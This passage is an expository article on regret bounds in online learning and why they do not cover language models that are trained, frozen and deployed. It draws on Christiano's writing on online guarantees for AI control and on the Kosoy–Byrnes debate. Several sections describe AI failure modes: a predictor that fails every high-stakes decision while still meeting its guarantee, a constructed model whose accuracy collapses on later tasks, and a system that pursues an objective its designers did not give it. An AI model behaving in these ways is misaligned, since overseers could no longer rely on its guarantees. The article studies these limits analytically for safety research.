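# Online-Learning Guarantees and AI Models That Are Trained, Frozen and Deployed

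## Regret, online learners and models with fixed weights

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that make a long series of decisions and learn from the result of each one before making the next. Its best-known results are regret bounds, which limit how much worse an algorithm does over the whole series than the best single option it could have stuck to from the start. Many of these bounds hold for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent to make the algorithm fail, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants assurances about AI systems.

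For most AI models in use today, a developer trains the model, fixes its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and serves copies of that version until a newer one replaces it. A guarantee about an algorithm that keeps learning does not automatically apply to a model whose weights are fixed.

### The online protocol and regret

An online learner works in rounds. In round $t$ it chooses a decision $x_t$ and incurs a loss $\ell_t(x_t)$, a number that is larger for worse decisions. It then receives feedback about the loss and updates itself before round $t+1$. It has no separate training phase, so its first decision counts as much as its last.

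Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on the subject, starts from a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses $x_t$, the adversary reveals the number, and the learner pays $(x_t - y_t)^2$. How should one score the learner? Suppose first that the numbers are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Someone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and pay its variance on average, so the natural score is whatever the learner pays on top of that. Now drop the assumption and let the numbers be arbitrary. There is no longer a mean to aim at, but there is still a best single guess in hindsight, and it can take the mean's place. This gives the definition of regret against a comparator $u$:

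$$R_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

The comparator class is the set $\mathcal{U}$ of alternatives that $u$ may come from. Regret without further qualification means regret against the best of them:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

In the guessing game, a learner that guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ after $T$ rounds, whatever the adversary does. For 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 41 in total, or 0.004 per round.

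Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that $R_T/T$ tends to zero. On average, the learner then does almost as well as the best fixed model in hindsight, as Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) write in their survey *Online Learning*. The literature calls such algorithms "no-regret", which is a bit misleading because total regret may keep growing forever. Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the term because he found it too "charged with emotion".

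The value of a regret bound depends heavily on the comparator class. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, defines regret against the best prediction rule in hindsight "out of a restricted set". If every rule in the set errs 40% of the time, a learner with negligible regret may also err about 40% of the time. A richer set is a more demanding benchmark, but the learner's regret against it is usually higher.

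Learning online and having low regret are also separate properties. The notebook page *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) points out that an algorithm can learn online while aiming for something other than low regret, such as low expected error.

The feedback step also varies. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a learner that must assign one of ten labels to each item. After each attempt, it may learn the correct label or only whether its own label was right. The second case is a bandit problem, in which the learner sees the result only of the option it chose. Such a learner has to explore, which means choosing some options to find out about them. A spam filter's situation is more unusual, because users give feedback only on the emails it let through.

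### Hedge

The standard example of an algorithm with a regret bound is Hedge, also known as exponential weights, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997. The learner has $N$ "experts", which can be any fixed sources of advice, such as 16 weather models or 16 settings of one program. In each round the learner picks an expert to follow, every expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all $N$ losses.

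The obvious strategy is to follow whichever expert has the best record. This works very well on i.i.d. data, but it can fail completely on other data. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two experts. The first incurs losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the second incurs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the expert with the best record is always the one about to incur a loss of 1. The strategy therefore loses nearly 1 per round, while either expert alone loses about ½ per round on average, so its regret after $T$ rounds is about $T/2$.

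Every deterministic rule for choosing one expert has this problem, because an adversary who can predict the choice can always give that expert a high loss. The learner can avoid this by randomising its choice, provided the adversary fixes each round's losses before the draw. Hedge randomises as follows.

1. Give every expert the same weight, $w_{1,i} = 1/N$.
2. In round $t$, follow expert $i$ with probability $w_{t,i}$.
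3. Observe the losses $\ell_{t,i}$ of all the experts. The learner's expected loss is $h_t = \sum_i w_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

The positive number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Unrolling the updates shows that $w_{t,i}$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}$, so an expert's weight depends only on its total loss so far, $L_{t-1,i}$. Hedge goes back to following the leader when $\eta$ is very large, and the weights barely respond to losses when it is very small.

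The proof of the bound is short. De Rooij and colleagues replace $h_t$ by a quantity that is easier to add up, the "mix loss" $m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_i w_{t,i}e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$. Over $T$ rounds the intermediate terms cancel and leave

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_{T,i}}\Big) \le L_T^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta},$$

where $L_T^*$ is the total loss of the best expert. The inequality holds because the sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as the best expert's own term. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding then shows that $h_t$ exceeds $m_t$ by at most $\eta/8$ in any round. Together,

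$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

One can read the first term as the price of not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second as the price of reacting to each round's losses. The choice $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes them equal and gives

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.047, so an expert with the maximum loss in a round has its weight cut by roughly 4.6% before rescaling. If half the experts lose 1 in the first round and the other half lose nothing, their weights move from 0.0625 each to about 0.061 and 0.064. These small changes compound, so an expert whose total loss is 100 above the leader's has less than a hundredth of the leader's weight. Each of the two terms in the bound is about 59, so total regret is at most about 118, or 0.012 per round. If the best expert averages a loss of 0.20,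 Hedge's expected average loss is at most about 0.212, and this doesn't require knowing in advance which expert will be best.

The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so going from 16 experts to 256 raises it from 118 to about 167. The number of rounds has a larger effect on average regret. Over 100 rounds, the same formula gives a bound of 0.12 per round, ten times the figure for 10,000 rounds. The bound also matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest sequences. A learner that does not know $T$ beforehand can guess a horizon and restart with double the guess whenever it runs out, which makes the constant in the bound somewhat larger.

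The restriction to losses between 0 and 1 matters because the bound grows with the range of the losses. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and $L$, which changes the second term to $\eta T L^2/8$. With the learning rate retuned, the whole bound is $L$ times as large. If the loss in one round can be a thousand times the ordinary loss, the worst-case guarantee has to allow for that.

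### Moving comparators and average cases

Regret against a fixed alternative is an undemanding standard when the world changes. If the best decision in January is a poor one in June, no single alternative does well over the year, and matching the best of them proves little. Dynamic regret allows the comparator to change from round to round:

$$R_T(u_1,\dots,u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t).$$

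No algorithm can keep dynamic regret small against every sequence of comparators, since a comparator that moves freely could have the perfect answer in each round. The bounds therefore depend on how far the comparator moves in total, which Orabona measures by the path length $\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert$. A best guess that jumps between 0 and 1 five times in 10,000 rounds has a path length of 5. For suitably well-behaved convex losses and a bounded set of decisions, ordinary online gradient descent achieves sublinear dynamic regret if the path length grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. A more elaborate method, which runs several copies with different learning rates and combines them with a version of Hedge, achieves it if the path length grows more slowly than $T$.

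Bayesian regret relaxes the standard in another direction. All the bounds so far hold in the worst case. One can instead assume that some known prior distribution $\mu$ generates the environment $M$, and average over it, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) does:

$$R_{\text{Bayes}}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}^{M}[R_T].$$

Here the inner expectation is the algorithm's expected regret when $M$ is the true environment. The average can be low even if regret is very high in an unlikely environment. Suppose that an algorithm has a regret of 1 in every round in an environment with a prior probability of 1%, and no regret in any other. Over 10,000 rounds its Bayesian regret is 100, below Hedge's worst-case guarantee of 118, but its regret in the unlikely environment is 10,000. The average is also unreliable if the prior is inaccurate.

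### How a language model reaches its users

A current language model typically goes through two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it better predicts the next piece of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers, human or automated judgements of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. The developer then fixes the weights, tests the resulting version and copies it onto many machines, where it answers many users at once. What users type usually doesn't change these weights, but records of use may go into the training of a later version, which eventually replaces this one.

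The practice of training a model and then freezing it is much older than language models. Hoi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that traditional machine learning trains a model on the whole data set at once, then deploys it with few updates or none. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, call today's language models "static-after-shipping" and consider this a major obstacle to agents that have to recover from mistakes and refine their strategies as they work.

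Training resembles the online protocol in that the network makes predictions, incurs a loss and updates. Regret analysis applies to stochastic gradient descent, the basic method behind such training, under assumptions about the shape of the loss. Online-to-batch conversion, a theorem that builds on this connection, turns a regret bound over training data into an error bound for one fixed model. However, training uses the developer's data and ends before the model is deployed.

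Training and deployment differ in several respects at once, and it is easy to run them together.

| | Usually in training | Usually in deployment | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change at every step | Stay fixed | A recommender that its operator fine-tunes every day |
| Mistakes | Cheap and expected | Can do real harm | A robot that damages itself while it learns |
| Contact with the world | Little, often inside a sandbox | Real users and real tools | A model that browses the live web during training |
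| Inputs | The developer selects them | Users supply them, and they drift | A game-playing agent that reaches new positions as it improves |

In the exceptions, either the weights are fixed or mistakes matter, but not both. During testing before release, the weights are fixed, as in deployment, but mistakes matter little, as in training. When a company uses a half-trained model internally, mistakes already matter even though the weights are still changing.

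The rows also affect different parts of the theory. Whether the weights change determines whether the update step can take place. The severity of mistakes determines whether losses have a reasonable upper limit, which the Hedge bound requires. The source of the inputs determines whether a result that assumes i.i.d. data applies. So anyone who argues that a regret bound fails "in deployment" ought to specify which of these they mean.

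### Three things that may be frozen

Even "the model no longer learns" is ambiguous. For example, a support assistant might misstate a shop's refund policy. A customer corrects it, and it gets the policy right for the rest of that conversation, but it repeats the mistake when the next customer opens a new one. Some months later the developer releases a new version, trained partly on records of such corrections, and the mistake disappears for everyone.

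The weights were frozen from the day of release, but the model's state could still change within a conversation. The correction became part of its context, the text the network reads before it produces each reply. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes this division for an agent acting in an unfamiliar environment. The agent chooses its action $a_t$ from a distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current situation, $C_t$ is the record of what has happened so far, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. After each step the record grows, $C_{t+1} = U(C_t, (s_t, a_t, r_t))$, where $r_t$ is the reward. The weights stay fixed, so all the adaptation takes place in $C_t$.

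This state usually lasts until the conversation ends or the record outgrows what the network can read. Lin and colleagues allowed only three attempts per task because their models could read at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments). Some systems save notes from one session to the next, which prolongs the state without changing the weights.

The third thing that could be frozen is the series of releases, but it normally keeps changing. Together, the developer, the training process and the successive versions form a system that decides, observes and updates, though very slowly. On this view, a round is a release rather than a reply. If a developer used Hedge to choose among 16 training recipes and released 12 versions, the bound would allow a total regret of about 4.1 over 12 rounds, or 0.34 per release on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a much weaker guarantee than 0.012. Interpreting a regret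 bound for an AI system therefore requires knowing what counts as a round.

### Policies as maps from histories

Under the formal definitions, fixed weights do not rule out a single deployed copy of a model being an online learner. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025), a policy is a sequence of functions $\pi_t : \mathcal{H}^t \to \mathcal{A}$, each of which maps the history of past actions and rewards to the next action. *A Bit Better?* (2021) uses nearly the same definition, except that the function returns a probability for each action. Under both definitions, the output can change as the history gets longer, without any change inside the function.

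Hedge fits this description because it runs the same program in every round and changes only the experts' weights, which a fixed formula computes from past losses. These weights are part of Hedge's state, whereas a neural network's weights correspond more closely to the program. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, also follows a fixed rule, choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one given the history so far. People wouldn't usually call either algorithm frozen, because its behaviour improves with experience.

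A network with fixed weights can, in principle, be an online learner, as long as it takes its own history as input and responds to it in the right way. Researchers have built on this idea for a decade. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries internal activity forward from step to step, on a stream of different tasks. After training, the policy was fixed, but it could still adapt to a new task because its choices depended on everything it had seen in the current episode. The procedure reset the internal activity at the start of each episode, which erased the adaptation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) calls a policy that conditions on a long history an "algorithm", and trains a network to imitate the whole course of another algorithm's learning.

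Lin and colleagues carry the idea over to language models and give it a regret of its own. Their agent attempts the same task $M$ in $T$ episodes. The environment starts afresh each time, but its rules stay the same, and the transcript of earlier attempts remains in the context. If $G^{(e)}$ is the total reward in episode $e$ and $J^\star(M)$ is the expected reward per episode of the best possible policy for that task, the in-context regret is

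$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(M) = T\,J^\star(M) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\Big].$$

This is ordinary regret, with rewards in place of losses and a strong comparator that plays the task optimally from the first episode. A good in-context learner uses some of its early attempts to find out how the task works and earns more reward later as a result, so its regret grows slowly with $T$.

The definition does not guarantee that a particular network has low regret. A network that ignores its history is still a map from histories to actions, but a constant one, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts on a task it handles badly. There is a proof that Hedge has low regret, but nobody derived a trained language model's weights from such a proof, so a claim that the model has low regret needs either a theorem about what its training produces or measurements of how it behaves.

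## Why a regret bound does not cover a model after its updates stop

The simplest argument against applying regret bounds to deployed models has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A theorem such as the Hedge bound is about a learner that updates after every round.
2. A frozen model does not update.
3. So the theorem places no useful limit on a frozen model's losses after its updates stop.

The regret bound applies to the training process, but users get a model that no longer updates. This argument is mostly right, though both premises need some qualification and the conclusion is weaker than it may sound.

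### Learners that stop

For Hedge, the proof itself depends on the updates. The terms in the sum of mix losses cancel only because each round's weights come from updating the previous round's. If the updates stop after round $S$, the cancellation stops there too. For the remaining rounds, all that is left is the assumption that no loss exceeds 1. With a learning rate tuned for $S$ rounds, this gives

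$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{S\ln N}{2}} + (T-S).$$

With two experts, 1,000 rounds of updates and 9,000 rounds without them, the regret bound is about 19 for the rounds with updates plus 9,000 for the rest. This bound would hold even if the model did as badly as possible in every round after the freeze.

However, some regret theorems do cover learners that stop. An explore-then-commit strategy tries each option a fixed number of times, picks the one with the better record and never reconsiders, which is close to train-then-freeze. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) calculates its expected regret for two options with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, whose means differ by $\Delta$. If the learner tries each option $n$ times and then commits for the rest of the $T$ rounds, its expected regret is

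$$\Delta\Big(n + (T-2n)\,\Phi\big(-\Delta\sqrt{n/2}\big)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The term with $\Phi$ is the probability that the worse option happens to have the better record, so that the learner commits to it.

With $\Delta = 0.2$ and 10,000 rounds, a learner that tries each option 50 times has a 16% probability of committing to the worse one, and its expected regret is about 324. With 288 trials of each, the probability falls to 0.8% and the expected regret to about 73. With 450 trials of each, the expected regret rises to about 92, because the extra exploration adds more regret than it prevents.

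This result depends on the rewards keeping the same distributions and the learner knowing roughly how many rounds are coming, conditions that deployed models rarely meet. If the learner explores for the same 288 trials per option but then runs for a million rounds, its expected regret rises to about 1,700, because it has a 0.8% chance of settling on the wrong option, which adds 0.2 to its regret in each of those rounds.

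*Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) proves a general version of this for assigning treatments to a sequence of subjects. If the length of the exploration period cannot depend on the total number of rounds, $T$, every explore-then-commit policy has worst-case expected regret that grows linearly with $T$, which is the worst possible rate. If the length can depend on $T$, the best such policies achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and policies that don't separate exploration from commitment do better. The linear rate applies to a developer who doesn't know how long a model will stay in use, even if the world never changes.

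### Updates without feedback

The second premise is true of a frozen model's weights. But the model may still adapt through its context, and whether this adaptation has low regret is a separate question.

An online learner needs feedback as well as updates, and many deployed models get no feedback. A model that answers a legal question usually receives no signal about whether the answer was correct. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a similar case in his 2015 post *Online guarantees and AI control*, in which a developer trains a predictor on pairs of questions and answers and then uses it for questions to which nobody knows the answer. Many models fit the training pairs, including one that predicts what the developer would answer and one that predicts the truth. An online guarantee can't distinguish between them, because the rounds on which they differ never produce a loss.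 Christiano notes that the developer can't test for the right behaviour either, since a developer who could test for it could also train on it, at least a bit.

So leaving the updates on would not be enough to restore the bound. Someone also has to keep supplying the losses.

### Two experts whose error rates swap

A frozen model may do very well even when no guarantee applies. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and 10,000 rounds, and each error adds 1 to the loss. In the first 1,000 rounds, A is wrong 40% of the time and B is wrong 60% of the time. After seeing these rounds, the developer chooses A and freezes the model. For the remaining 9,000 rounds, the error rates either swap or stay the same.

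| | Rates swap | Rates stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the model frozen on A | 5,800 | 4,000 |
| Errors of B | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Regret of the frozen model | 1,600 | 0 |
| Expected regret of Hedge | At most about 59 | At most about 59 |

Hedge has a learning rate of about 0.024 here. After 1,000 rounds, A has made 200 fewer errors than B and has about 99% of the weight. When the rates swap, B takes another 1,000 rounds to catch up, and for most of that time Hedge keeps following A, which is now the worse expert. B has about 99% of the weight by round 3,000. Overall, Hedge makes about 4,230 errors in expectation, a regret of about 30. Its guarantee allows a bad period after the swap but rules out one that goes on indefinitely.

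If the rates stay the same, the frozen model has zero regret and does slightly better than Hedge, which needs some of the early rounds to identify the better expert. This is possible because the comparator $u$ in the definition of regret makes the same choice in every round, so every member of the comparator class is a frozen policy. A developer might happen to deploy the best of these policies, but has no assurance of having chosen it.

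A better rule for choosing between A and B would not help, because the first 1,000 rounds look the same whether or not the rates later swap. Suppose the frozen model follows A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Over the 9,000 rounds after the freeze, its expected regret is $1{,}800p$ if the rates swap and $1{,}800(1-p)$ if they don't. For any $p$, at least one of these is 900 or more, and both grow in proportion to the time in service. To do better, the developer has to assume something about how the later rounds relate to the earlier ones.

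Language models can have the same problem, at least when someone builds it in. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructs a model from several policies, each of which answers tasks correctly up to a certain year and refuses later ones. A policy with a 2024 cutoff and one with a 2026 cutoff perform equally well on tasks from 2024. After the initial training, the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Further training on newer tasks moved it to the 2025 policy and then to the 2026 one, but its accuracy on tasks from 2027 remained 0%. The experiment is evidence that a model can perform well on past data and fail completely on the next year's, but because the policies were built in deliberately, it is not evidence that ordinary training tends to produce this failure.

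### Batch and online guarantees

Christiano preferred online guarantees despite knowing their limits. *Online guarantees and AI control* discusses how to make the assumption that an AI system predicts well precise enough to reason about what one could safely build with the system. It compares two versions of the assumption, both relative to a class $C$ of other predictors.

- The batch guarantee covers a predictor that has seen enough training examples and then receives a new one from the same distribution. In expectation, it does almost as well as the best fixed predictor in $C$.
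- The online guarantee covers any sequence at all. The predictor's total performance over the sequence is close to that of the best fixed predictor in $C$.

Christiano considers the batch version "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because the data a system receives after training usually comes from a different distribution. The online version avoids this problem, and for prediction it is almost as easy to achieve. Once the next data point arrives, the learner can score every predictor in $C$ on it, including those it didn't use, so regret grows only with the logarithm of the size of $C$. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the learner may have to try each candidate to find out how good it is, so regret can grow in proportion to the size of $C$. For 1,000 candidates, this means a factor of 1,000 instead of about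 7.

Neither the batch guarantee nor the online guarantee covers a model that its developer trains, freezes and then deploys on different data. The batch guarantee still applies after learning stops, but it requires the data distribution to stay the same. The online guarantee does not have that requirement, but it assumes that the model keeps learning.

### Points earned on trivia

Christiano's main worry about the online guarantee applies even if the learning never stops. The guarantee covers only total performance, so good predictions in unimportant rounds can make up for terrible ones in the rounds that matter. For example, a predictor might be far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. If each correct prediction of the detail offsets one completely wrong prediction about an important decision, and there are more trivial details than important decisions, the predictor can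 be wrong about every important decision and still do at least as well as any human overall, which satisfies the guarantee.

For example, suppose 50 of 10,000 predictions are important. A human expert gets all 50 right and makes 500 errors on the rest. The predictor gets all 50 wrong but makes only 400 errors on the rest. It makes 450 errors in total and the human makes 500, so its regret relative to the human is negative.

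Christiano regards this behaviour as very unnatural, since such a predictor could easily be much better. The proposed remedy is to enlarge the comparator class to include simple modifications of the predictor itself, such as every strategy that a human could carry out while consulting it. In the example, a human could follow the predictor on trivia and ignore it on important decisions, making 400 errors. The predictor has a regret of 50 against this comparator.

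That is an improvement, but a regret of 50 may still be within the bound. Hedge's worst-case guarantee for 10,000 rounds is about 59 even with only two alternatives, and it is higher for a class as large as all the strategies a human could carry out. Giving important decisions more weight doesn't solve the problem either. If an important error carries a loss of 100 instead of 1, the 50 errors add up to a loss of 5,000, but the range of the losses is also 100 times as large, so the bound rises to about 5,900. The remedy therefore rules out failure on all the important decisions only when they outnumber the errors the bound allows. Christiano calls it "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

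### Whether training can use up the regret

Christiano later discussed deployment with Wei Dai, who had asked how online guarantees fitted into iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to have many calls to a model work together on a task too hard for a single call and to train the model on the results. Dai suggested that a good online guarantee would make a system immune to distribution shift, because the guarantee assumes nothing about the inputs. Christiano replied that the guarantee applies to average performance over a long sequence. A system trained for a while and then deployed "could perform arbitrarily poorly after deployment", at least until it receives corrective data, which would generally come too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

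Dai then pointed out that the bound on total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If a learner has already incurred all the regret the bound allows by the end of training, Dai argued, it can't incur much more afterwards, whatever inputs it receives. For Hedge with two experts, the bound is about 19 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after 10,000, so such a learner could incur only about 40 more over the next 9,000 rounds. This ignores the somewhat larger constant for a learner that doesn't know the number of rounds in advance.

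Christiano agreed with the mathematics but called the plan "extremely infeasible". The developer would need to know the exact bound and to search for inputs on which the model fails until they had found every mistake it could make.

In the two-expert example, Hedge has made about 429 errors by round 1,000 and B has made 600, so Hedge's regret against B is about −171. When the rates swap, the bound allows Hedge to make up to 230 more errors than B in the remaining rounds, and Hedge makes about 200 more. Total regret since the start of training remains low, but a user who arrives at round 1,001 sees only the 200 extra errors. Training could use up the allowed regret against both experts only if they made equally many errors in training. Any alternative that did worse in training and does better later leaves room for more errors. All of this assumes that Hedge keeps updating. If it stops at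 round 1,000, its regret against B grows by nearly 0.2 in every later round, however much of the allowed regret it used up in training.

Dai also considered a learner whose total regret is still below the bound. If it is 1,000 below, the learner could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this too, but didn't think it mattered for the intended purpose, which was to have a model repeatedly test whether another model was robust. Average performance is what matters in this low-stakes setting, because if 10% of the tests fail, the others still work and one can run more.

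Dai and Christiano still disagreed about models that need human involvement in training. Dai pointed out that their "missing" regret, meaning errors the bound allows but that had not yet occurred, might appear at any time after deployment. Correcting them would then require more oversight and more training data, and human feedback might by then be far too slow to keep up with AI systems. Christiano conceded that this could happen and added that the same is true of any machine learning system.

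Christiano was still fairly optimistic that a model could learn enough from humans to remain reliable on arbitrary inputs, particularly if one could break tasks down into very simple questions. Assuming that iterated amplification works at all, Christiano put the chance of reducing the human's role to small questions, or eliminating it, at better than 50%. If neither happened, Christiano wasn't sure that one could do anything formal about the problem. The regret bound did not support this optimism, which was about how models generalise.

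### Bounds for an unknown prior

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on a general theory of intelligent agents for AI alignment, expects regret bounds to hold much more widely than anyone can currently prove. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit $\gamma \to 1$, relative to some natural prior. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a reward $k$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and one with $\gamma = 0.999$ about 1,000. As the horizon gets longer, the reward an agent loses because it didn't know the environment from the start should become negligible.

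According to Kosoy, deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, also satisfies such bounds, although nobody can yet specify the prior or how quickly the regret vanishes. Kosoy also says in the post, more cautiously, that Q-learning, a classic method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, certainly has a bound of this kind, but that little can be proved about the version that uses a deep network.

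Without the word "natural" in this claim, even the model frozen on A would qualify, because its Bayesian regret is zero under a prior that is certain that A is always the better expert. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research programme, lists requirements for a suitable prior: it should give more probability to simpler hypotheses, be rich enough to describe the real world, and make good policies feasible to compute. Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, already learn in a way that fits such a prior. But researchers can prove results of this sort only for much poorer priors, such as those covering environments with a small number of states and no traps (states after which good performance is permanently out of reach).

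There has been some progress towards describing the prior. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) draws on earlier findings that simple models, which use only a few of a large network's parameters, take up a large share of the possible parameter settings. That would act somewhat like a prior favouring simplicity. Still, *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post about a paper predicting a scientific theory of deep learning, describes pessimism about such a theory "basically everywhere", including among the people who build AI systems.

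One doesn't need to know the prior exactly. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains that a wrong prior multiplies the regret by a factor that depends on how far it is from the true one. To see why, let $q$ be the assumed prior and $p$ the true one, and let $R(M)$ be the expected regret in environment $M$, which is never negative when the comparator is the best policy for $M$. Then

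$$\sum_M p(M)R(M) = \sum_M \frac{p(M)}{q(M)}\,q(M)R(M) \le \max_M \frac{p(M)}{q(M)} \sum_M q(M)R(M).$$

If the assumed prior gives a certain kind of environment a probability of 1% when the true figure is 10%, and it underestimates no other kind by a larger factor, expected regret is at most ten times what it would be under the assumed prior, so sublinear regret stays sublinear. But if the assumed prior gives that kind of environment zero probability, the factor is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. For a deep network whose prior nobody can write down, it is hard to know which case applies to a new situation.

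Kosoy's research has moved towards guarantees that don't require the true environment to be among the learner's hypotheses. In Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis assigns each decision a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution from that set in each round, and its choice may depend on the past. They prove improved regret bounds for two special cases, but don't address whether an efficient algorithm can achieve them. The framework makes considerably weaker assumptions about the world, but its theorems are still about a learner that continues to respond to what it observes. Even if Kosoy is right about deep reinforcement learning, the claim is about the algorithm while it learns, and would not cover a policy frozen after training.

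### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes doubts that the claim would hold for highly capable systems, pointing out that many reinforcement learning algorithms don't look remotely Bayesian. Kosoy replies that the claim is about a property one should want from an algorithm, low Bayesian regret, however the algorithm works inside.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that a system can't come up with new concepts at a human level unless it learns by trial and error which lines of thought are worth pursuing. Such a system would set itself subgoals and make plans, and might end up pursuing something other than the objective its designers gave it. There may be no provable regret bounds for algorithms like this, or the proofs would have to deal explicitly with this kind of failure. Byrnes would be suspicious of a proof that ruled out the failure without addressing it.

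Kosoy answers with an analogy to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack within its assumptions without listing them. In Kosoy's framework, a system that pursues the wrong objective corresponds to a malign hypothesis in the prior, so the theory can represent the problem. I think this is a good answer to the complaint that such proofs are too easy, but it doesn't show that a proof exists for any algorithm capable enough to worry about. Byrnes's worry is also harder to dismiss for a frozen model. A policy that pursues the wrong objective may have done well throughout training, and once the updates stop, later losses no longer correct it.

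Kosoy doesn't present the theory as an assurance about today's language models. In a later discussion, a commenter doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to building a safe language-model agent. Kosoy replied that they would not usually consider making such agents safer a viable route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising.

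## Turning a regret bound from training into a guarantee for a fixed model

The batch guarantee that Christiano compared with the online one covers a frozen model as long as the data distribution stays the same. Online-to-batch conversion derives such a guarantee from a learner's regret on i.i.d. training data.

The idea dates back to Littlestone (1989), *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, which proposed running an online algorithm over the training data, collecting every prediction rule it used, and choosing the rule that did best in a separate test. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, gave the modern version. They found the tools from online learning powerful enough that the rest of the proof needed only elementary statistics.

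### The conversion and its proof

Suppose that the training examples are i.i.d., and let $F(x)$ be the expected loss of decision $x$ on a new example. In round $t$ the learner commits to $x_t$ before it sees example $t$. Since $x_t$ depends only on earlier examples, example $t$ is a fair test of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t(x_t)] = \mathbb{E}[F(x_t)].$$

For a fixed comparator $u$, the expected loss in each round is just $F(u)$. Adding up the rounds, using the definition of regret and dividing by $T$ gives

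$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F(x_t)\Big] = F(u) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T(u)]}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss of a model drawn at random from the successive versions $x_1,\dots,x_T$, called iterates. If a developer picks one iterate at random and freezes it, its expected loss therefore exceeds that of the best comparator by at most the average regret. If the loss is convex, the developer can average the iterates instead, because the loss of the averaged model is at most the average of the iterates' losses.

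Hedge had a regret of at most 118 with 16 experts and 10,000 rounds. The frozen model follows each expert with a fixed probability, equal to that expert's average weight over those rounds. If the rounds are i.i.d. training examples, this model has an expected excess loss of at most 0.012. The bound carries over because Hedge's expected loss is linear in its weights, so the expected loss of the average weights equals the average of the expected losses.

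This is an average over possible training sets, and a developer has only one of them. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona proves a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F(x_t) \le \min_{u}F(u) + \frac{R_T}{T} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{T}},$$

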